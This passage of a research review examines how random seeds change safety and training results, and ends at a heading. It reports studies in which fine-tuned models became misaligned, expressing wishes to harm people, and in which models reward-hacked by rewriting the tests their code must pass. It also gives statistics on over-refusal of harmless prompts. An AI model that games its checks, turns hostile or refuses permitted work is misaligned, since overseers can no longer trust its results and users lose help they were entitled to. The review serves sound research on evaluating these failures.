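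The papers differ partly because they measure different things. *The Illusion of Diversity* averages 32 attempts at each problem over six benchmarks, which removes much of the noise. In *AdaC-GRPO*, total accuracy hardly changed between seeds, but accuracy at a single difficulty level had a standard deviation of up to 4 points. *OpenThoughts-Agent* found variation of 2.7 to 5.3 points on individual benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks, although the averages were within 2 points of each other.

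These explanations come mostly from comparing papers that differ in model, task and algorithm, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes. It is also risky to apply a spread measured in one setting to another. In CRAX, with the same eight algorithms and ten seeds, the confidence interval was about ±5% of the mean on two tasks but about ±30% on three others.

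## How much do safety results change when only the seed changes?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless, ordinary questions and answers can make it refuse fewer unsafe requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how well this finding holds when the seed changes. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, two general-purpose datasets. They ran each of the four model-dataset combinations with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Each checkpoint was then tested on the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Its harmfulness score is the share of those requests it fulfilled, according to a judge model.

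After four passes, the Llama models trained on Dolly scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. With 440 prompts, chance on individual requests gives scores in this range a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so the highest and lowest scores of five equally harmful models would differ by 9 points or more only about 1% of the time. But this was the most extreme of 40 cases (four combinations, five checkpoints and two settings for random word choice). Two runs of one method can finish this far apart, but most runs were closer together.

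The main conclusion held in every case: fine-tuning made the open models substantially more harmful than they had been. Another result also rests on five seeds. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on the same questions but with answers that Llama itself had written, harmfulness was much lower than with the datasets' original answers, so the content of the answers matters more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. (GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own interface, became less harmful, perhaps because OpenAI adds safeguards there.)

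One run would not have been enough to reliably show a smaller effect in the same study. A model's *temperature* sets how randomly it chooses each word, and at zero it always chooses the most likely one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models every time, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team using a single seed could have found a decrease.

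### Refusals that flip without any training

At a temperature of 0.7, part of the spread comes from testing rather than training. When Fraser and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model five times, its score generally varied more from test to test than the original model's did.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much safety labels vary when the same model answers the same request repeatedly, with no training involved. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Across all 20 answers, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Across the five answers at temperature 1.0, it changed for 13% to 24%. At temperature zero, it still changed for 5% to 12%,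 partly because of GPU rounding and partly because of the judge. In 154 cases, one model gave five word-for-word identical answers to the same request, and in 9 of those cases the judge did not give all five the same label.

Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. Most unstable requests were ones where the right answer is debatable. They included 89% of the requests for copyrighted text but none of those about self-harm.

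These flips matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how a model handles one particular request, but much less when comparing overall scores, because they largely cancel out. Even if a quarter of the 876 requests were pure coin tosses, the refusal rate would vary between tests with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Sampling more answers from the same model reduces this noise further, but not the differences between training runs.

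### Two curves from one safety recipe

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They used three versions of the training data with two seeds each, and tested the models after every pass through the data, for up to twelve passes. The table gives the largest difference between two runs with the same data and the same amount of training.

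| Measure | Test prompts | Largest difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of political manipulation | 6,000 | 4.1 points |
| Refusal of harmful prompts that closely resemble harmless ones | 1,539 | 3.1 points |
| Over-refusal of their harmless counterparts | 1,539 | 6.5 points |
| Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous | 250 | 8.0 points |
| Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks | 2,915 | 2.3 points |

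López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that over-refusal is the least stable measure. The small size of XSTest may explain much of that, since an 8-point gap is only 20 prompts. If the models were refusing about 70% of these prompts, as they did after training on one version of the data, chance variation on individual prompts would produce a gap that large in about one of every 20 comparisons, and the 8-point gap was the largest of 35.

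The 4.1-point difference in political refusal is smaller, but it is better evidence that the seed changed the model. With 6,000 prompts, independent random variation on each prompt would give the difference a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points. The observed difference is five times that, so one seed did produce a model that refused more often.

That gap is large enough to reverse a comparison. One version of the data combined refusals with the model's own answers to harmless requests. After twelve passes, its two runs had refusal rates of about 74% and 78% on the political prompts. Another version, which used borrowed answers and added harmless political questions, had rates of about 74% and 76%. With only one run of each, the first version could have come out 4 points ahead or nearly 2 points behind.

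### Luck inherited from pretraining

All these studies compared runs that started from the same pretrained model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) also varied the pretrained model in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three small language models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They then gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples. The resulting 150 models each answered 3,212 harmful prompts that were worded to get around refusals, with 20 answers per prompt.

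Chang and colleagues then split the variance in how often the models failed to refuse:

| Source of difference | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Safety-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

With only 25 datasets, the intervals are too wide to rank the three sources firmly, but luck in pretraining and safety training together accounted for about half of the variance. Suppose we take one model from each of two randomly chosen datasets. If all the differences follow a bell curve, the model from the safer dataset will refuse more often about 75% of the time. That figure ranges from 61% to 82% across the interval for the pretraining data.

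Two models that fail equally often may fail on different prompts. To measure this, Chang and colleagues calculated each model's failure rate on every prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the limited number of answers. The average correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models trained on different data. Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets.

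With a correlation of 0.811, models still share most of their weak points. On the 10% of prompts where one model failed most often, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed only about 7% less often. Each pretraining run also has its own pattern of failures, which reusing the seed doesn't reproduce. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, the new models agreed with the original and with each other barely more than models with different seeds did.

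This limits what a team can learn by repeating methods A and B on one base model. Chance features of the base model cancel out of the difference between the methods' scores only if they affect both methods equally. A's training data might instead happen to repair this base model's particular weaknesses. A could then lead at every checkpoint and with every fine-tuning seed, yet do no better than B on another base model pretrained on the same data. Running more fine-tuning seeds would make the team more confident in A without testing whether its lead holds on other base models.

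Chang and colleagues did not test whether the better of two safety-training methods changes with the base model, so their study doesn't show how often this happens. The question matters a lot for a paper that recommends method A to everyone, but less for a team that will only ever fine-tune one model.

### Misaligned with one seed but not another

Some safety results look more like an event that may or may not happen than a score that varies. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by expressing a wish to harm people. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this in 12 open models. They fine-tuned each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds for nearly all the models. The fine-tuned models then completed each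 of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and six with neither. The remaining model had results for only one seed. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code model scored than its secure-code counterpart.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
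|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

"Misaligned with one seed" overstates the difference between seeds in the last three rows. In all three, the effect had the same direction with both seeds, and Llama-3.1-70B only narrowly missed the 5% threshold. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply that the 0.95-point difference between the seeds has a standard error of about 1.4, so the seeds may not differ at all. The effect is probably moderate in these models, and one run is too few to detect it reliably. A researcher would have reported emergent misalignment in two models using only seed 100, but in five using only seed 200.

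The seed also changed when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training before it sets in. With seed 100, Qwen3-235B still showed no significant misalignment at step 24 of 40, when it had learned 97% of the coding task. With seed 200, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 12, when it had learned 75% of the task. Choosing step 24 based on a pilot run with seed 100 would therefore have meant stopping the seed 200 run too late.

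On a test of truthfulness, whether early stopping worked for two of the models depended on the seed. With seed 200, Llama-3.1-70B learned 93% of the task before it became less truthful, but with seed 100 it became less truthful before it had learned any of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had the same problem with seed 200 but not with seed 100.

The seed seems to matter less when training pushes models more strongly toward the harm that the test measures. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, which is much closer to that harm, and all 12 became misaligned.

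Safety results also vary between reinforcement learning runs. In *reward hacking*, a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check instead of doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests that its code must pass. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce, with open models, an Anthropic experiment in which reward hacking led to broader misalignment. The models consistently learned to hack, but severe misalignment appeared only on some evaluations and in some runs. The runs also differed in model and settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed.

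In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen models to solve programming problems that contained a loophole, and recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited it. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times, changing only the seed. They then repeatedly split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and used one group to predict the median step in the other. The predictions were off by 24% on average. The two groups' rankings of the eight recipes, from earliest hacking to latest, had a correlation of only 0.67. At that correlation, any two recipes would come out in the same order in both groups about three times in four.

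Even five runs per recipe often fail to show which recipe delays hacking longer. With one run each, the curves can look very convincing, because when one run starts hacking before the other, a large gap opens and lasts until the second run starts exploiting the loophole too. A similar gap appears in ordinary training when one run starts improving later than the other.

### What an average hides

Suppose nine out of ten runs of method A produce a model that gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, and the tenth produces one that does so 40% of the time. The average is 5.8%. If every run of method B gives 5.8%, the two methods have the same average, but A wins nine out of ten single-run comparisons, probably leading from start to finish. Yet a team that trains one model with A and releases it has a 10% chance of releasing a model that gives unsafe answers about seven times as often as any model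 B produces.

A few repeats can easily miss a bad run, as with the collapsed runs in reinforcement learning. Five runs of A would include no bad run 59% of the time, and it would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A developer that tests each model before release can discard a bad one, provided its tests cover the behaviour that went wrong.

Apart from variation between runs, low failure rates are hard to compare because they require many test prompts. Distinguishing a 20% failure rate from a 40% one takes about 80 prompts per model, with a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% under the same conditions takes about 23,500 per model. In a test of 1,000 prompts, a model that fails 0.1% of the time will fail once on average, and 37% of such tests will show no failures. A model with no failures on SORRY-Bench's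 440 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.7%.

López-Ávila and colleagues found unsafe-response rates of about 0.14% with one seed and 0.28% with the other for one version of their data. The second rate is twice the first, but a single extra unsafe answer on the smallest of the three benchmarks would make a difference almost as large. They left out relative measures of spread for this reason. A lead throughout training is especially weak evidence when rates are this low, because the same one or two prompts can decide it at every checkpoint.

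### Ahead on refusal, behind on over-refusal

The same version of the data, which contained only refusals, had a much larger effect on harmless prompts. After four passes, the model refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. It also refused 85% of requests for political manipulation, up from 9%, and its rate of unsafe responses on the three general benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.14%. Plots of these last two measures would show a large improvement but not the increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

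A simple model explains how both can happen. Suppose a language model learns to give each prompt a danger score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Harmful prompts score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, the group averages are 2.6 standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold until the model refuses 97% of harmful prompts raises refusals of harmless ones to 25%. Refusal has improved by 7 points and over-refusal has worsened by 15, but the model is no better at telling the groups apart.

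By this calculation, the political prompts and the XSTest prompts were 0.7 standard deviations apart before the refusal-only training and 0.4 afterward, so the training made the model more cautious but no better at telling the two groups apart. When López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless political questions that closely resembled harmful ones, refusals of the harmless questions fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of their harmful counterparts fell only from 92% to 88%. The separation between these groups rose from 1.8 to 2.9 standard deviations, which is a real improvement, although a plot of the refusal rate alone would show it as a loss. The drop in over-refusal is also more than four times the largest difference the researchers saw between seeds on that measure.

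A seed can also shift a model's threshold for refusing. If one run becomes more cautious early on by chance and stays that way, it can score better on refusal and worse on over-refusal at every checkpoint.

The team comparing methods A and B combines the measures into one score, which shows the trade-off only if the mix of prompts is sensible. In the threshold example, the more cautious model handles 97% of harmful prompts and 75% of harmless ones properly, while the less cautious model handles 90% of each. The less cautious model therefore scores 90 with any mix, but the more cautious model scores 86 with equal numbers of both kinds and 93 with four harmful prompts for every harmless one.

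## What can more checkpoints from the same run tell you?

Testing ninety more checkpoints from the team's existing runs of methods A and B shows how noisy the test is and roughly where each run's score has settled, but not how a run with another seed would have turned out. Finding that out takes new runs, and a second pair would cost the team as much as the first, far more than testing the extra checkpoints.

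### A hundred checkpoints are not a hundred experiments

Suppose both curves have levelled off, and the team averages the gap over K checkpoints. If g₁ to g_K are the gaps, the variance of their average is

Var(average) = (1/K²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(gᵢ, gⱼ),

where the sums cover every pairing of checkpoints, including each checkpoint with itself. The covariance of two gaps measures how strongly they tend to be high or low together. If the gaps are independent, only the K self-pairings contribute, and the variance is that of a single gap divided by K. Checkpoints from the same run share much of their luck, so the other K² − K pairings contribute too.

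In the simplest case, the gap consists only of a run offset and checkpoint noise. The covariance between any two checkpoints is then the variance of the offset, and the formula becomes

Var(average) = offset variance + (noise variance / K).

More checkpoints reduce only the checkpoint noise. The table assumes that the methods are equally good and that the standard deviation is 2 points for the offset and 3 points for the checkpoint noise. The third column is the standard error the team would calculate from the scatter of the checkpoints, and the last column is how often a t-test using that standard error would wrongly find a difference at the 5% threshold.

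| Checkpoints | True standard deviation of the average gap | Standard error the team would calculate | Equal methods look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.21 | 0.95 | 36% |
| 100 | 2.02 | 0.30 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 93% |

As more checkpoints are tested, the true standard deviation levels off at 2 points, but the calculated error keeps shrinking because an offset that is the same at every checkpoint adds nothing to the scatter. Testing more checkpoints therefore makes the false conclusion more likely. New runs don't have this problem. Four pairs of runs, each tested once, would reduce the true standard deviation to 1.8 points, while checkpoints from one pair can't reduce it below 2.

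If luck fades instead of lasting, longer training helps, but saving more often still doesn't. Suppose the team has 100 checkpoints and nine-tenths of the gap carries over from each one to the next. Their average is about as precise as the average of six independent checkpoints. Saving ten times as often during the same runs would give the team 1,000 checkpoints, but neighbouring ones would be more alike, so the average would still be about as precise as one from six independent checkpoints.

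### What late checkpoints can measure

The best case for using checkpoints comes from *Signal and Noise* by Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), who studied which benchmarks are steady enough to guide pretraining decisions. They trained 20 language models with a billion parameters each, varying only the random initial weights in ten and only the data order in the other ten. For each benchmark, they measured how much the score varied over the last checkpoints of a run and how much it differed between runs.

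Benchmarks with more noise between late checkpoints also tended to have more noise from initialisation and data order. A straight-line fit to late-checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in initialisation noise across benchmarks and 86% of the variation in data-order noise. Part of this correlation may come from test size, because a benchmark with few questions gives noisy scores whatever the source of the variation.

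A team can use this result to choose between tests. If scores on one refusal test vary much more than scores on another over the last checkpoints of a run, they will probably also vary more between seeds. Training the 20 models took 23,000 GPU-hours, so a measure that requires only one run is very useful.

A noisy benchmark can still be useful if the differences between models are large. Heineman and colleagues therefore divided the spread of scores among models trained on 25 different datasets by the noise between late checkpoints. The higher a benchmark's ratio, the more accurately small models' scores on it predicted which of two datasets would produce the better large model (the correlation was 0.79). Neither the spread nor the noise alone was a good predictor of this accuracy.

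How a benchmark scores answers can greatly change this ratio. On Minerva MATH, a set of math problems, the ratio was 1.9 when the researchers counted exact answers and 88.6 when they used the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. With that change, the share of dataset pairs that small models ranked correctly rose from 51%, no better than guessing, to 90%.

Heineman and colleagues also tested averaging scores over the last few checkpoints. This raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 benchmarks. Most individual benchmarks changed by less than a point, and a few got slightly worse. When the researchers used unfinished runs to predict which would finish ahead, smoothing the curves helped at almost every stage of training.

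Checkpoints still can't substitute for seeds. R² shows whether two quantities rise together, not whether they are the same size. If scores varied five times as much between seeds as between checkpoints on every benchmark, R² would be 1, but error bars calculated from checkpoints would be five times too small. Heineman and colleagues averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints before measuring the differences between runs, so averaging late checkpoints did not remove those differences.

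Heineman and colleagues describe checkpoint noise as an alternative to seed noise that takes less compute, which is reasonable for choosing benchmarks. For comparing methods, however, Verma says that only the spread between independent runs can show how many seeds are needed. The relationship that Heineman and colleagues found between the two kinds of noise may also not hold for fine-tuning, where some runs fail outright. A run that fails early can stay at a low score, so its checkpoints would vary little even though another seed might have scored 40 points higher.

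### What the training log adds

Early measurements can make a comparison slightly more precise if there are many runs. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained three image classifiers on each of three datasets, with 50 runs per combination. Huang then adjusted each run's final accuracy for its validation loss (its error on held-out images) a third of the way through training:

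adjusted accuracy = final accuracy − θ × (early loss − average early loss).

Here θ is the slope of the line that relates final accuracy to early loss across runs of the same model. If runs with high early loss tend to finish with low accuracy, θ is negative, and the adjustment raises the scores of runs that started badly. This removes some of the luck from the final scores and can reduce their variance by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between early loss and final accuracy.

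Huang fitted the slope separately for each model. One model may have a lower early loss because it really is better, and a single adjustment for both models could remove part of that difference. The reported difference between the models' average scores stays the same, and only its confidence interval changes.

With 50 runs per model, the interval became narrower in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. The largest reduction was equivalent to adding about ten runs of each model. The interval became wider in all nine comparisons with ten runs per model, because ten runs are too few to estimate the slope well.

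Searching the logs for a better statistic made the adjusted scores noisier than the raw ones in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, Huang's procedure took at least 672 candidates, picked the one that best matched final accuracy in some runs, and used it to adjust the scores of others. In hindsight, every combination had at least one useful statistic, but the procedure couldn't reliably find it with so few runs.

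A team with one run per method can't use this adjustment. It can see the early loss of A's run, but it doesn't know whether that loss was unusual for method A.

### When one seed is enough

Verma thinks using one seed is sometimes defensible, citing EAGLE-3, a system that speeds up text generation by having a small model draft several words for a larger model to check. Verma measured how many drafted words the larger model accepted at a time. The standard deviation between prompts was only 0.082, and changing the sampling temperature moved the result by only 1.6 percentage points. Verma used these figures to estimate an uncertainty of about ±2 points without running a second seed.

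Verma would also accept one seed for a measurement of generation speed if it covers repeated batches, but not for a two-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning or a claim that a method is stable across runs. Verma had earlier claimed, based on one seed, that a compressed 4-bit number format caused no loss of quality, but withdrew the claim after working out how many seeds it needed.

The measurements that Verma accepts describe a fixed system, so more prompts or more batches can make them more precise. Verma also states a broader principle, that one seed is enough if measurements within a single trial show that the variation between seeds must be small. That seems too permissive for trained models, because testing one run of A on more prompts can't show how the next run would turn out.

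### Picking the best checkpoint

Many teams report the highest score a run reached rather than its last one. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will then be 1.5 points too high on average, or 2.5 points with 100 checkpoints. If the team saved 100 checkpoints from A's run and ten from B's and reported the best score from each, A would appear about 1 point better even if the methods were equal. A method with noisier scores also gets an advantage, because doubling the noise doubles the inflation.

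Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this inflation in 75 runs on mathematics and common-sense questions, using models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. The median difference between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, so it seemed that choosing checkpoints well could improve scores considerably.

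For each run, the researchers randomly split the test questions in half 200 times. Each time, they chose the checkpoint that scored highest on one half, then compared it with the run's final checkpoint on each half separately. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by an average of 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34). Almost all of the apparent gain was luck on the questions used to choose the checkpoint.

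Choosing a checkpoint with a separate set of questions gives an unbiased estimate of the gain, but Chang and colleagues found no clear gain that way either. In 60 mathematics runs with about 300 validation questions each, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 0.01 points (−0.33 to 0.35). They then trained 12 new models on common-sense questions, using 1,024 validation questions and a procedure fixed entirely in advance, and the gain was 0.09 points (−0.06 to 0.22). Keeping the final checkpoint was about as good as choosing one, although these intervals allow for a small real benefit and using more validation questions did lead to better choices.

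Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was worse than keeping the final one, by 0.70 points in the mathematics runs and 0.96 in the common-sense runs. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found a similar weakness when they used validation loss to choose DPO training settings. On a scale from 0 for the best available settings to 1 for the worst, the settings with the lowest loss averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks. Choosing by validation loss can therefore select the wrong model, even though a loss curve may look smoother than a curve of test scores.

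Small tests make the inflation worse. One of Verma's checkpoints, from a model trained to answer questions by searching, scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from one benchmark and 41.7% on about 36 from another. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. The margin of error with 36 questions is about ±16 points, so the original ranking of the checkpoints depended heavily on which questions Verma used.

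### Stopping when one curve is ahead

A team that watches the curves during training may be tempted to stop as soon as A is ahead. If the gap between the runs is a random walk that favors neither method, A's run leads at one or more of ten checkpoints 82% of the time. So even if the methods are equal, a team that can stop whenever it likes will usually get the chance to stop with A in front.

Waiting for a statistically significant lead reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the team knows how much the gap typically moves per step. At each checkpoint, it compares the gap with the range that would contain 95% of unbiased random walks by then, and it stops if the gap is outside that range. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of checkpoints tested.

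| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

The looks share most of their random variation, so these figures are lower than for independent tests, where ten looks would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. But if the team kept training and looking forever, it would be certain to get a false positive.

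A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of confidence intervals, one for each look, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. With ordinary 95% intervals, that guarantee holds only for a single look chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the team can look as often as it likes and stop for any reason.

One way to build such a sequence starts with the likelihood ratio between some drift and no drift. If there is no drift, this ratio changes like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt. By *Ville's inequality*, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Otherwise, stopping at $20 would leave the gambler with more than $1 on average, which fair bets can't do. If the team declares a difference only when the ratio reaches 20, its chance of ever making a false claim is at most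 5%.

The team doesn't know which drift to test for, so it can average the ratio over many possible drifts. If σ is the standard deviation of a step, and the drifts follow a normal distribution around zero with the same standard deviation, the ratio reaches 20 after k steps when the gap exceeds

σ × √((k + 1) × (2 ln 20 + ln(k + 1))).

To turn this into an interval for the drift, the team runs the same test against every possible value and keeps those the test has not ruled out.

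The freedom to stop at any time raises the threshold. In the earlier example, luck gives the final gap a standard deviation of 3 points after ten steps. A single planned test at the tenth checkpoint would require a gap of 5.9 points, but the confidence sequence requires 9.1. Huang suggests combining confidence sequences with adjustments based on training logs, so that a team could stop sooner, but leaves this for future work.

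A valid confidence sequence can show that one run is ahead without showing that its method is better. Suppose the methods are equal, both curves have levelled off, and A's run has a lasting 2-point lead due to luck. If the checkpoint noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, a confidence sequence for the average gap will typically exclude zero after about 20 checkpoints. This is correct for these two runs, because A's lead is real and will last. But the guarantee covers only this pair, and a new pair with new seeds could just as easily favour B.

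Using changes in the gap instead of the gap itself doesn't avoid this, because if luck makes A's run learn slightly faster throughout, the gap drifts just as it would if A were the better method. To draw conclusions about the methods, the team can instead apply a confidence sequence to pairs of runs, checking the results after each new pair and stopping when the evidence is strong enough.

### Curves that really cross

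An early lead can also mislead when luck plays no part, because one method may learn faster but have a lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues describe reinforcement learning curves with an S-shaped formula:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (h/C)^s).

Here C is the computing power spent so far, h is the computing power at which the run has made half its total gain, and s controls how steep the curve is. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, some design choices mainly changed the speed of learning. For example, when the model generated new answers continuously while it trained, it reached about the same ceiling sooner. Changing the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, raised the ceiling. They conclude that methods that look better with a small amount of computing power can be worse with a large amount.

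Two imaginary methods show how this can produce a long lead. Both start at 20%, with s = 1. Method A has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. Method B has a ceiling of 60% but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. A leads until 5,000 GPU-hours, when both reach 45%, and B leads from then on. If the team stops at 4,000 GPU-hours, it will see A ahead at every checkpoint. It will see the same if it repeats the runs with new seeds, unless luck is large enough to hide the difference.

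More checkpoints can help with this problem because they show the shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted their formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. Predictions for other methods also matched longer runs when training was stable. But a forecast to twice the original budget is fairly modest, and a curve fitted to one run reflects that run's luck.

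A falling learning rate can cause crossings too, as in Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also points out that with the widely used cosine schedule, the planned length of training affects the learning rate at every step. Halfway through a 1,000-step run, the rate is midway between its highest and lowest values, whereas a 500-step run would already have reached the lowest. A's lead at step 500 of the longer run therefore doesn't show that A would win a 500-step comparison. Even if luck were not an issue, ten checkpoints from one run would not test the methods at ten training lengths.

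In the warmup experiments in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, the runs occasionally changed order when the learning rate fell, and these changes favoured longer warmups. That consistency suggests a real effect rather than luck, although all the runs used one seed.

Mahadik and colleagues trained models of five sizes with many combinations of DPO settings, and found that the first 20–30% of training gave useful information about the final ranking. But the differences between settings were often large. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. Two carefully tuned methods are likely to be much closer, so their early ranking would be less reliable. A partial run also predicts how that same run will finish, which depends partly on luck. Even if the lead follows a random walk that favors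 neither method, the halfway leader finishes ahead three times out of four.

Some automated searches depend on early rankings. *Successive halving* trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this method on learning curves from 28 mostly simple learning algorithms on 265 datasets. Their curves plot error against the amount of training data rather than training steps. They found that crossing curves made it harder for successive halving to choose well, since it can drop a candidate that starts slowly before it would have taken the lead.

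A crossing in one pair of runs could come from luck or from a real difference between the methods. If the difference is real, new pairs of runs should tend to cross in the same direction and at roughly the same stage of training.

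## How should two training methods be compared?

New pairs of runs can show which method is better only if the team decides in advance what to measure and what counts as one observation. Many researchers neglect this. In *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, Williams (2026) recalls reviewing five papers for a leading conference and finding a satisfactory comparison in only one. Williams also notes that researchers rarely compare learning algorithms, as opposed to the trained models they produce.

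Williams borrows the distinction between fixed and random factors from experimental design. A *fixed factor* takes only the values the experimenter wants to compare, such as methods A and B. A *random factor*, such as the seed, takes values from a large set, and the experimenter wants conclusions that also hold for values not yet drawn. A developer would choose the best values for settings such as the learning rate rather than draw them at random, so the team should tune those settings and average over the seeds.

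### Decisions to make before training

The team needs one number from each run and should choose how to calculate it before seeing any curves. The final score is the natural choice if the team will release the last checkpoint. Averaging the last three checkpoints reduces the noise from any single checkpoint. The area under the learning curve also reflects how quickly the model learned. Patterson and colleagues use an equivalent measure, the average height of the curve, for agents whose reward during training matters in itself.

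These summaries can disagree. In the two imaginary S-shaped curves from the previous section, A learns faster but B has the higher ceiling. After 8,000 GPU-hours, B leads by 2.4 points on the final score, but A leads by 1.3 points on the average over the whole curve. A team that calculates all three summaries and reports whichever looks best can raise its false-positive rate from 5% to as much as 15%.

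Both methods also need the same budget, which is harder to define than it sounds. In *QLPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a variant of GRPO meant to shorten a model's answers. It samples 16 answers to each question and trains on eight of them, favouring short correct answers and long incorrect ones. Their standard GRPO samples eight, so they also ran GRPO with 16. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 16-sample GRPO was about as accurate as QLPO (58.2% against 58.4%), but its answers averaged 14,734 tokens, against 8,090 for QLPO. The extra samples alone therefore don't explain QLPO's shorter answers.

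Tuning can bias a comparison as much as the budget can. If the team tries ten settings for A and uses the default for B, A will probably look better even if the methods are equally good. Patterson and colleagues recommend two stages. In the first, the team tries a range of settings for each method, with several runs per setting, and widens the range if the best setting is at the edge of that range. In the second, it trains new models at the chosen settings with new seeds and compares the methods using only these runs.

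The team must also decide whether to pair runs by seed. In the model that Williams describes, each score is a sum:

score = overall average + method effect + seed effect + remaining noise.

Pairing runs by seed and subtracting B's score from A's within each pair cancels the seed effect the two methods share. If the seed effect has variance s² and the remaining noise has variance e², the average difference over n seeds has variance 2e²/n with pairing and 2(s² + e²)/n without it. Pairing doesn't help if seeds that are good for one method are no better than average for the other, and it leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. With three runs per method, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side with pairing and 2.8 without, so pairing gives a narrower interval only if it reduces the standard error by more than about a third.

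The plan should include a same-method comparison, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise running before testing any changes to a recipe. They also ran a control similar to a placebo, in which chance replaces the supposedly important part of a method. They had selected 15,607 training examples by a score for how clearly each one showed its reasoning, and they predicted that these would beat a random selection of the same size by more than 2 points. The gain was 0.5 points.

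### How many seeds are enough

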